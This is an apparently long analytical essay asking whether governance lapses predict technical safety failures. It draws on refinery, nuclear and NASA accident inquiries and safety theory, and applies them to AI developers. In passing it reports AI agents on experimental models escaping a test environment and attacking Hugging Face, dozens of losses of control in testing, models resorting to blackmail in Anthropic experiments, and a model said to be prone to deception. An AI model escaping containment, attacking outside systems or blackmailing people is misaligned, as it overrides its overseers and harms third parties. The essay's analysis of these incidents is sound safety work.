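# Does poor governance predict technical safety failure? Evidence from hazardous industries and AI developers

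## The inference from governance lapses to unsafe engineering

A governance failure is a breakdown in how an organization is directed and held to account. For example, a board can't do its job, management drops a public promise, or managers retaliate against an employee who raised a concern. A technical failure is a product, plant or AI model that behaves unsafely because of how people designed, built, tested or maintained it. People often infer from a governance failure that a technical failure is likely too. Safety researchers have long studied this inference in nuclear power, chemicals, offshore oil and hospitals. It is now common in arguments about the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

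The inference usually runs that a company broke its word, silenced its staff, or let investors take control of its board, so its models are probably unsafe. This relies on an unstated assumption that badly governed organizations also build less safe systems. That assumption is an empirical claim, and it could be true of only some lapses.

California made this inference in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents (programs in which a model acts on computers by itself) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state sued on November 16, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the "predictable result of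 an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. Most of its opening allegations, however, concern engineering and monitoring. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. These allegations can be judged without any theory of the company's culture, but a bad culture would be a reason to expect more failures from the same company.

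Musk gave a purer example on the witness stand. He co-founded OpenAI, later founded xAI, and sued OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked what he knew about the company's safety protocols, Musk answered that it couldn't be safe because it sought to make a profit. His answer relied on the profit motive in place of technical evidence. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) records a milder claim from the same testimony, that for-profit status "creates some safety risk" and that xAI, also a for-profit, has the same problem. That concession weakens the argument considerably, because a feature that both companies share cannot show which of them builds the safer model. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and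 did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Lawmakers reason in the same way. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal cites two reports in a single sentence: that OpenAI restricted an independent audit of the Hugging Face attack, and that changes at the company left its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Restricting an audit is a management decision, whereas proneness to deception is a property of a model that has to be measured. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry that week, calling the company's activities before the breach "reckless" and accusing it of withholding details. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply that it had investigated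 extensively and published a detailed report.

### Kinds of governance failure and of technical failure

"Governance failure" covers events that differ greatly in how directly they affect engineers' work. The least direct involve ownership and board structure, which include who owns the company, who appoints its directors, and what other interests those directors have. Musk's argument about profit falls into this category. A change of ownership may eventually alter what engineers do, but several layers of management separate owners from engineers.

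Broken public commitments are a second kind. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 lawmakers signed a letter in August 2025 accusing the company of violating its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, gives the dates in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google opened the model to the public on March 25 and published the model's first safety report on April 16. It later added a mention of outside testers but did not name them. Google had pledged to assess a model's risks before deployment, and its spokesperson said that the company had done so. PauseAI therefore claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of that pledge, but it alleges an explicit violation of a separate pledge to explain governments' role in testing. The timeline is evidence that Google's reporting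 was late and thin, but not that the model was faulty.

Broken commitments are also awkward as evidence, because a company can break only the commitments it has made. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades for nine developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. These four companies also ranked highest of the nine.

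Suppression of internal dissent is more closely tied to engineering, because the employee who raises a concern has often seen the fault. Florida makes this charge against OpenAI in a 2026 suit over harm to users of its chatbot, ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings." If the accusation is true, the warnings are better evidence about the product than their suppression is, but outsiders usually learn only of the suppression.

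The governance lapses closest to unsafe engineering are those in the safety decision process itself, such as skipping a required review or going ahead after a bad test result. A skipped test is a governance failure that can also directly allow a fault to survive. The California Attorney General alleges this kind of lapse at OpenAI, claiming that the company broke its internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

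Critics tend to group these kinds of lapses together. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released a long compilation called "The OpenAI Files." The headline of the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) combines three of the four kinds. According to Fortune (2025), the compilation raises questions about both the company's leaders and its overall commitment to safety. The length of such a list is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it depends partly on how many people went looking. If a board's conflicts of interest turn out to reveal little about engineering, finding ten of them is not much more informative than finding one.

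The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* examines 11 cases from industries such as nuclear power and finance and sorts failures differently, into institutional, procedural and performance failures. An institutional failure is a lack of commitment from executives, and a procedural failure is a mismatch between a policy and the procedures or training meant to carry it out. Performance failures include both employees ignoring a process and automated systems malfunctioning. The scheme suits compliance officers but not the question of whether bad governance goes with bad engineering, because it groups human lapses with machine faults.

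Technical failures also need to be separated by type. Some appear as unsafe behavior in use. In July 2025, for example, a version of xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The public sees these failures, so they are fairly well recorded, but a product with more users will produce more of them.

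Others are alignment failures that researchers find in tests. An alignment failure is a technical failure in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Nolan describes experiments by Anthropic in which leading models, left with few other options, frequently resorted to blackmail. The number of such failures that become known depends on how hard a developer looks and how much it publishes. The Hugging Face attack fits partly in both groups because it began inside a test and ended in an outside company's systems.

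Most critics worry about the faults that nobody has found yet. People can only estimate these from known failures, the quality of the testing and, if the inference is sound, the company's conduct.

### Cause, prediction and the inability to check

The claim that a company's governance makes its models suspect may mean that bad governance *causes* technical failure. For example, a company might cut testing short to meet a launch date, or an engineer who fears being fired might not report a bug. The California lawyers use "result of" in this causal sense. Supporting the claim requires tracing how a lapse led to a fault in a particular case, or showing that engineering improves after governance does. If the claim is true, reforming the company's governance should make its models safer.

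A weaker claim is that bad governance predicts technical failure without causing it. Suppose a company short of money dissolves its oversight committee and also cuts its testing budget. Restoring the committee would not restore the budget, but an outsider who had heard only about the committee would be right to worry about the tests. Prediction is enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model, but a legislator deciding whether to require oversight committees needs to know whether the committees themselves prevent failures.

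The weakest claim is that the lapse shows only that outsiders cannot check the developer's safety work. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, the report on capabilities, limits and safety tests that leading developers normally publish. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called this "reckless" and, as Nolan reports, publicly questioned which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

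Both of them could be right. A missing report removes reassurance, but by itself it leaves readers with the estimate they already had for that kind of model. It is bad news about the model only if companies with poor results are more likely to stay silent, a predictive claim that needs its own evidence. Marks did have some separate evidence, in examples of Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Those examples are observations of the model, so they would count just as much if xAI had published a system card on the day of release.

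California's lawyers blame the attack on OpenAI's culture and, within a few paragraphs, allege that the company stonewalled investigators by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. If true, the allegation gives a court good reason to compel disclosure, but it is much weaker evidence about how the models behave, because a company that expects a lawsuit has legal reasons to withhold documents whether or not its engineering is sound.

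### Measuring the link

Correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. Suppose a regulator scores fifty refineries on management and counts their leaks. If the better-managed sites tend to leak less, but with many exceptions, *r* might be −0.3. The square of *r* is the shared variance, the part of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Here it is 0.09, or 9 percent. The other 91 percent is related to other factors, such as the age of the equipment, or is due to chance. A correlation of this size can be real and still be little help in predicting leaks at any single refinery.

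A likelihood ratio suits the single case better. It measures how many times more often a sign appears when the suspected fault is present than when it is absent. If 60 of every 100 developers with unsafe models had broken a public pledge, against 30 of every 100 with safe ones, the ratio would be 2. If broken pledges were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1, and a broken pledge would not be evidence of an unsafe model, however shocking each case was. The ratio for retreating from pause commitments may be close to 1, since the four best-graded developers have all done it and it does little to distinguish them.

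Safety engineers also distinguish leading indicators, which precede and predict incidents, from lagging indicators, which reflect past ones. If a plant's emergency relief valves start to open more often, that is a leading indicator, while last year's count of fires is a lagging one. Governance lapses are useful to an outsider only to the extent that they are leading indicators. For example, a board crisis that comes to light because a product failed can't warn outsiders of that failure.

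The last distinction is between personal safety, which protects workers from everyday injuries, and process safety, which controls failures in the hazardous process itself, such as leaks, fires and reactor faults. Hopkins (2009) illustrates it with airlines, where nobody would judge flight safety by the rate of injuries that keep staff off work. He also cites Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an excellent injury rate but managed its major hazards poorly.

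BP made the same mistake, with worse consequences. On March 23, 2005, an accident at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The panel that later investigated the company's safety culture found that BP had reduced its personal injury rates and wrongly took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable (CBS News, *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*). In an advisory on the accident, the U.S. Department of Energy (2007) wrote of a "false sense of confidence." BP's numbers were accurate but measured a different kind of safety. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it took a falling rate of offensive chatbot replies as evidence that it could contain autonomous agents.

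### Why researchers count small incidents

Disasters are too rare to compare well-governed and badly governed organizations by their accident records. A well-run plant might have a one-in-1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and a badly run plant ten times that, or one in 100. The badly run plant would still have a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a major accident. A researcher who followed twenty badly run plants for a decade would expect about two accidents, and would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none. The Future of Life Institute's index would provide an even smaller sample, since it covers nine AI developers.

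The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and that it may make people complacent. They then forget what a safeguard was for and let it deteriorate.

So researchers count lesser events that happen often enough to compare. AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* describes the chemical industry's standard way of arranging them, a pyramid with major process incidents at the top, followed by less severe incidents, challenges to safety systems, and lapses in operating discipline at the base. The top two tiers are lagging indicators and the bottom two are leading ones. The scheme rests on the assumption that small events precede large ones, so a rise near the base may warn of more serious incidents.

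The assumption holds only when small and large events share causes. Injury rates also count small events, and BP drew the wrong conclusion from them because a worker's fall and a refinery explosion have different causes. The MIT engineer Leveson, who sat on the BP panel, proposes deriving indicators for each system from a model of how that system could lose control of its hazards. This takes more work than counting what a company already records, and it makes companies harder to compare.

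For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a small process incident is probably a loss of control during testing. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 of these. We can't tell whether that number is high without counts from other developers that used the same definition and put similar effort into detection.

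## Why organizational failings might or might not reach the engineering

Incident counts can show whether badly governed organizations have more technical failures, but not how a boardroom decision could cause a fault in a reactor or an AI model. Sociologists and psychologists have proposed several explanations since the 1970s. Some imply that a governance lapse is good evidence of unsafe engineering, and others that it is almost no evidence. The explanations also differ on which lapses should worry an outsider.

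### Warnings that nobody heeds

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the British sociologist Barry Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters to look for common causes. He found rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from a more serious hazard. He later called the long period in which such failings build up the "incubation" of a disaster.

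Incubation begins with a settled belief about what is and isn't dangerous. Events that contradict the belief occur, but staff misread them, are distracted by a different problem, or assume that the person complaining doesn't understand the work. Because nobody treats the events as warnings, nobody builds the safeguards needed, existing safeguards decay, and hazards accumulate until something sets them off.

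If Turner is right, a governance lapse matters when it keeps people from heeding a warning. Dismissing a complaint from outside the company would be a bad sign, while a conflict of interest on the board would mean little unless it kept someone from listening. But he studied only disasters, which is a serious gap in his evidence, since plenty of organizations that never have a disaster must also ignore complaints. Because of this selection on the outcome, he could show how an ignored warning leads to disaster but not how often it does.

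### How executive decisions weaken defenses

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason explained in more detail how executives' decisions can affect equipment. He distinguished active failures, which are operator errors with immediate effects, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions that do no damage until something triggers it.

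Executives divide money, people and time between production and safety. They tend to favor production because spending on it brings quick and fairly certain results, whereas successful safety spending produces little that anyone can see. Line managers then respond to tight budgets with thin staffing, poor training or bad schedules. These leave workers tired, rushed or unaware of a hazard, so they make more errors. Most errors do no harm because alarms, automatic shutdowns and procedures catch them. An accident happens when an error coincides with gaps in all of these defenses.

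*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares the defenses to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Managers can also make holes directly, for example by approving a procedure that nobody can follow.

In this model, a failing that weakens every layer of defense, such as chronic understaffing, should be much worse than one that weakens a single layer. Suppose that a plant has four independent layers and that each misses one hazard in ten, so one hazard in 10,000 gets through all four. If bad management doubles the miss rate of one layer, twice as many hazards get through, but if it doubles the miss rate of all four, sixteen times as many do. Retaliation against staff may also weaken every layer, since each depends on people who will report its flaws.

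Reason's evidence came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had analyzed 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984. It identified 387 root causes and classed 52 percent as human performance problems and 33 percent as design deficiencies. Among the human performance problems, 43 percent were deficient procedures or documentation and only 16 percent were failures to follow procedures. Reason concluded that operators initiated only about 8 percent of all root causes, and that most of the rest came from maintenance or from organizational and managerial decisions.

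These figures are better evidence for latent failures than for a link to governance. The analysts classified 2 percent of the human performance problems under policy and 3 percent under deficient supervision, together less than 3 percent of all root causes. That may be an undercount, because someone describing an event at a plant is more likely to record a bad procedure than the executive decision behind it.

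Reason acknowledged that much remained to be shown. He compared his idea with the discredited theory that some people are accident-prone, which collapsed when researchers found that the members of the group with the most accidents kept changing. He wrote that his own theory would fail too if investigators could recognize latent failures only after an accident. But he cited one comparison of companies, matched on other variables, in which top management's concern with safety best distinguished safe companies from unsafe ones. He also noted that one deficiency, such as poor training, can cause many kinds of error, and that one kind of error can have many causes. So an outsider might correctly infer from a management failing that a plant has more faults, but couldn't tell from the failing where they are.

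### How engineers come to accept a known fault

Neither Turner nor Reason fully explains why competent engineers would keep operating a machine they know is misbehaving. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent ten years studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, explained this as the "normalization of deviance," in which people gradually come to accept as normal something their own standards forbid.

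Vaughan sets out the steps in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). A part behaves in a way the design does not allow, as when the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, began to erode. Engineers examine the damage, calculate a safety margin and conclude that the design could tolerate even more. Their decision becomes a precedent for accepting the next case. Some flights then return with little or no damage, so the engineers appear to have fixed the problem. Later the damage becomes so common that it looks normal, and officials move it to a lower risk category.

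Two other conditions kept anyone from stopping this process at NASA. One was a "culture of production," in which the schedule and budget left no room for thorough analysis of ambiguous problems. The other was "structural secrecy," Vaughan's term for the way an organization's layers hide how serious a problem is from the people who could intervene. Top managers and safety staff relied on project engineers for information, and the internal safety units depended on NASA for their funding and authority.

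This theory does predict a link between governance and engineering, but outsiders would struggle to use it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) concluded that NASA's staff believed they had followed the rules, which made them more confident that the shuttle was safe. She rejected the usual account that managers knowingly overrode safety objections because of the schedule. In the years before the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, there were not even worried memos about the foam that kept striking it. Outsiders looking for broken rules or silenced engineers would have found little.

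The lapses that matter here are undramatic, such as relaxing a limit each time someone exceeds it, or making a safety office depend on the projects it checks. An AI developer might similarly revise a threshold after a test result that would once have blocked a release.

### Organizations with unusually good records

From the mid-1980s, another group of researchers, based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants that did hazardous work with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in Little (2019), *High reliability organizations*, wrote that their premise was that a well-designed organization can compensate for the frailties of the people in it.

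In these organizations, leaders make safety a high priority and staff expect things to go wrong. People report small errors because they don't fear punishment, and managers treat each report as information about the whole system. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever has the relevant expertise, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing.

Governance is part of this mechanism, so the theory predicts a strong link between poor governance and technical failure. If managers punish people who report errors, the organization stops learning where it is weak. The political scientist Todd La Porte, in another chapter of NASA's volume, adds that reliable organizations need outside watchers such as congressional committees. By that reasoning, obstructing an auditor should also be a bad sign.

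Some evidence suggests that organizational failings tend to occur together. Branch and Olson's (2011) *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that an organization with a problem in trust, accountability or respect tends to have problems in the others. Retaliation against an employee is therefore a reason to suspect that a company treats people badly in other ways, but whether its equipment is also faulty is a separate question.

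The engineer Nancy Leveson is skeptical of this research. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that the researchers chose organizations with good safety records and credited those records to the practices they saw, although organizations with poor records might have had the same practices. The chosen organizations were also unusual. Their technology had changed slowly, and their staff understood it almost completely. Safety was often close to being their whole mission. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, for example, could postpone flights in bad weather. Letting a sailor abort a landing works because aborting is almost always safe.

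AI developers meet few of these conditions. They replace their models often, do not fully understand them and compete to release them. Rewarding people who report errors may still help these companies, but the safety record of aircraft carriers is weak evidence that it will.

### Accidents in well-run organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the main argument against a strong link between poor governance and technical failure after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some technologies combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators cannot foresee. Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads before anyone has time to understand it. In a system with both, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster, however well people run it. Perrow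 called these disasters "normal accidents." Backup devices may not help, since they add more parts and interactions.

Normal accidents would weaken the correlation between governance and safety failure because they happen in both well-run and badly run organizations. Suppose that mismanagement causes ten accidents a decade in a badly run group of plants and one in a well-run group. If complexity causes another ten in each group, the totals are twenty and eleven, so the badly run group has less than twice as many accidents instead of ten times as many.

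Writing after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Perrow (2011) accepted that management matters. He listed failed regulation and ignored warnings among the things that commonly accompany major disasters, and agreed that better regulation, design and training can always prevent more of them. But he argued that no amount of effort prevents them all, and that some systems are therefore too dangerous to exist.

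Leveson and colleagues doubt that whole industries have the fixed level of risk that Perrow assigned them. He rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as both complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He rated manufacturing low on both, although refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow conceded that he might have partly inferred an industry's coupling from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Engineers can also choose looser coupling. For example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

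Leveson and colleagues accept that a system can fail even when none of its parts has failed. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during its descent in 1999, the movement produced spurious signals. The software treated them as a landing and shut off the engines. The craft crashed, although its legs, software and engines had all worked as specified.

The loss looks like a normal accident that any organization might have had. But NASA's history of its own management (2013) places it in a period when funding cuts and efforts to reduce bureaucracy had raised failure rates. Both explanations may be right, because an organization short of money can afford fewer people to look for unexpected interactions.

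### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used the history of U.S. nuclear weapons to test Perrow's theory against high-reliability theory. He chose a hard case for Perrow, since the military had strict discipline and strong reasons to put safety first, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. If dangerous failures were common even there, that would cast serious doubt on the more optimistic high-reliability theory.

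Purcell (1999), reviewing Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, lists the book's main cases as the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system that followed it, and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland. Sagan used a later alert, in 1973, to check whether the military had learned from its earlier errors.

Sagan's research in formerly classified archives uncovered a series of close calls that challenged the optimistic view. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear for a saboteur and raised an alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. A safety review is very unlikely to have anticipated this sequence.

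The result is less decisive than it seems because, as Leveson and colleagues point out, a close call can be evidence of luck or of defenses that worked. Sagan also did not compare well-governed commands with badly governed ones, so his cases cannot show how much governance matters. But they show that an organization with strong reasons to be careful can still have dangerous faults, and that outsiders may not hear of them for decades.

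### Formal structure and daily work

Perrow's argument is about technology, but organizational sociologists have a different reason to expect a weak link between governance and technical safety. An organization's formal structure may have little to do with the work its people do, a gap known as decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt policies and create offices because outsiders expect them, while daily work goes on much as before. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a second form, in which people follow a policy faithfully but the policy does little for its stated goal.

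Either form could occur with an AI developer's safety framework, its published policy on which model risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches given thresholds. Staff might ignore the framework, or they might run every test in it and learn little because the tests are poor.

NASA is an example of an organization whose practice differed from its stated values. Before the Columbia accident, managers said that safety came first, but shuttle employees received screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Branch and Olson treat written documents and stated values as the surface of an organization's culture, and warn that observers cannot easily see its strongest assumptions.

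Decoupling can also make an organization safer than it looks. Operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that would have been unsafe in the circumstances, although Leveson and colleagues note that ignoring procedures has often caused accidents too. Similarly, a company's engineers could keep testing carefully while its directors fight for control. If decoupling is common, outsiders can learn little about a company's safety from a board crisis or a weak charter. They could still learn from a skipped test, because testing is part of the daily work.

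However, engineering is hardest to decouple from budgets and staffing, because engineers who can disregard a policy statement still can't run tests that nobody pays for. In Reason's account, budgets and staffing are the main ways that executives' decisions affect equipment.

### When haste or lack of money causes both

Governance lapses and technical faults could also occur together because haste or a lack of money causes both, as in the earlier example of the company that dissolved its oversight committee and cut its testing budget.

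In a hypothetical industry, half the companies are short of money. Among these, 60 percent have a governance lapse and 40 percent have a serious technical fault. Among the well-funded companies, 20 percent have a lapse and 10 percent have a fault. Within each half, lapses and faults are unrelated. But across the whole industry, about 33 percent of the companies with a lapse have a fault, compared with 20 percent of those without one. The correlation is about 0.14 and the likelihood ratio about 1.4, so a lapse is weak but real evidence of a fault.

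If a new law eliminated every governance lapse but left the companies' finances alone, a quarter of the companies would still have faults, as before. Outsiders, however, could no longer use lapses as a clue to which companies have faults. Anyone who could see the companies' accounts would never have needed that clue, because lapses don't help predict faults once it is clear which companies are short of money.

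NASA's history fits this account fairly well. Vaughan argues that the White House and Congress gave the agency too little money for its ambitions, and that the resulting pressure affected its safety organization and its engineering decisions. NASA cut safety staff and shifted oversight to contractors, while its engineers lacked the time and resources to analyze problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. NASA attributes the flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope's optics partly to cost-saving cuts to testing.

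After the Challenger accident, NASA reorganized its safety oversight and hired more safety staff. The pressure behind the original failings then returned, through space station deadlines and new budget cuts, and undid much of this before Columbia was lost in 2003. The case does not clearly test whether better governance would have worked, because NASA never gave its new headquarters safety office the direct authority that the Challenger commission had recommended, and the safety offices at its centers still got their funds from the activities they oversaw.

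Even if poor governance and technical failure share a cause, governance could still affect safety, since a strong board might refuse to cut testing short to meet a deadline. Showing this would take cases where governance improved while money and schedules stayed the same, and such cases are rare. After the Mars failures of 1999, for example, NASA's Mars program returned to more traditional management and received much more funding at the same time, so nobody can attribute its later results to either change alone.

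### What each theory predicts

None of these theorists put a number on the correlation. The sizes below are inferences from the mechanisms they describe.

| Theory | Expected correlation | Lapses that should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation (Turner) | Moderate | Dismissing complaints and warnings, especially from outsiders |
| Latent conditions (Reason) | Moderate, and stronger if one failing weakens many defenses | Cuts to staffing, training or maintenance |
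| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Moderate, but weak for lapses that outsiders can see | Repeatedly relaxed limits; safety staff who depend on the projects they check |
| High reliability | Strong | Punishing people who report errors; overruling experts; evading oversight |
| Normal accidents (Perrow) | Weak | Few, apart from the decision to build a complex, tightly coupled system |
| Decoupling | Near zero for boards and published policies, higher for daily practice | Skipped tests and reviews |
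| Common cause | Weak to moderate, and zero once the shared pressure is known | Lapses that reveal haste or lack of money |

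## What accident inquiries show and cannot show

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from accident inquiries. Investigators who can demand emails, budgets and maintenance logs can trace a head-office decision to its effect on a particular valve, which no survey can do. They have traced decisions this way in several well-known cases, more completely in some than in others.

### Texas City

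The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is the most fully documented case. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews for its 2007 report. It traced the neglect to the 1990s, when Amoco owned the refinery and maintenance spending fell by 41 percent. After BP merged with Amoco in 1999, BP's chief executive told business units to cut cash costs by at least 25 percent. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target, partly by cutting training, inspection and maintenance.

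On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At one point the display showed about 8 feet of liquid when the real level was 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. Managers knew before the startup that the level transmitter was malfunctioning, but nobody had repaired it. The central training staff had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator for practicing startups. A staffing assessment had recommended an extra control-board operator for every startup, but managers did not assign one.

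The tower overflowed into a drum with an open vent stack, a 1950s system with no flare to burn off escaping vapor. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed adding a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which ignited and killed 15 people in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. The cuts had weakened several layers of defense at once, as Reason's model would predict. BP's board contributed mainly through poor oversight of safety. No director was responsible for checking how well the company prevented major accidents, and the safety reports the board received left out the refinery's three major accidents of 2004.

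BP disputed that its budgets were to blame. A spokesperson cited in EHS Today's *CSB* said the company's own investigation had not named funding decisions as root causes. The CSB's evidence partly supports BP, since Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity. Its maintenance spending also rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, although breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns accounted for much of the increase. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel) found too little information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. It is well established that repairs were not done, but less certain how far head office's budget targets were the cause.

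In July 2004, Texas City's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining. But between 2002 and 2004, the number of leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The injury rate was the only safety measure in the staff bonus scheme, with a weight of 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for cost. BP counted a death the same as any other injury, so the three deaths in 2004 could have little effect on the rate. Refining executives considered intervening at the site but held back because injury rates had improved.

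The two kinds of safety diverged because managers worked on only one of them. In 2004, staff filed 48,000 observations of how people worked, but the program rarely covered equipment or process hazards. In the consultants' survey that winter, workers said that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe.

Outsiders could have seen part of this, including that 23 workers had died at the site in 30 years. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had called a similar drum unsafe in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement. It had made only one planned process-safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998, and after the explosion it found 301 willful violations. The most informative documents stayed inside the company, including a 2002 study that, after more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, warned of a major accident.

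### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, tubes that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel cracked and leaked cooling water containing boric acid, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors. The acid ate a pineapple-sized cavity through about six inches of steel. When workers found it in March 2002, only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and the lining had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

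Managers had weakened inspection as a safeguard. They repeatedly blocked efforts to clean and inspect the lid because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The congressional auditors did not examine the conduct of the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, because other investigators were doing so. In *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force faulted FirstEnergy for failing to make sure that safety issues got enough attention. The task force also blamed the commission itself and the wider industry.

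This lapse was very hard to recognize from outside, even for a regulator with inspectors stationed at the plant. The inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors, but did not realize what these meant. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 1999 staff had to clean the plant's air coolers nine times, though the coolers had needed no cleaning for several years before. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that it had noticed each of these problems but had not seen what they meant together. While the lid was corroding, the commission rated the company a "good performer," so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

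The reactor type was a better guide to which part of Davis-Besse might fail than anything known about its operator, FirstEnergy. After cracks were found at another plant, the commission asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of 2001 or explain why they didn't need to. According to NIRS, an antinuclear group, every other U.S. plant like Davis-Besse had already found cracks. FirstEnergy asked to wait until the end of March 2002. The commission had drafted a shutdown order, but agreed to let the plant wait until mid-February.

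### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and broke open the heat shield on Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven astronauts. In the summary that Spaceflight Now published, the investigators gave as much weight to NASA's history, budgets and organization as to the foam.

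The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identifies NASA's 1996 contract handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor as an important decision. Under the contract, NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and lost much of its own safety expertise. These changes weakened its ability to check the contractor's work and to challenge the belief that foam strikes were harmless. During the flight, a team of engineers studied the strike but had little direct connection to the managers in charge. The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault* reports that those managers missed opportunities to assess the damage.

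Governance is less directly linked to the technical fault here than at Texas City. The contract did not cause the foam loss, since tanks had shed foam on flights long before 1996. Poor governance better explains why NASA tolerated the foam loss for so long, which Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" describes, and why its managers reacted so weakly to the last strike.

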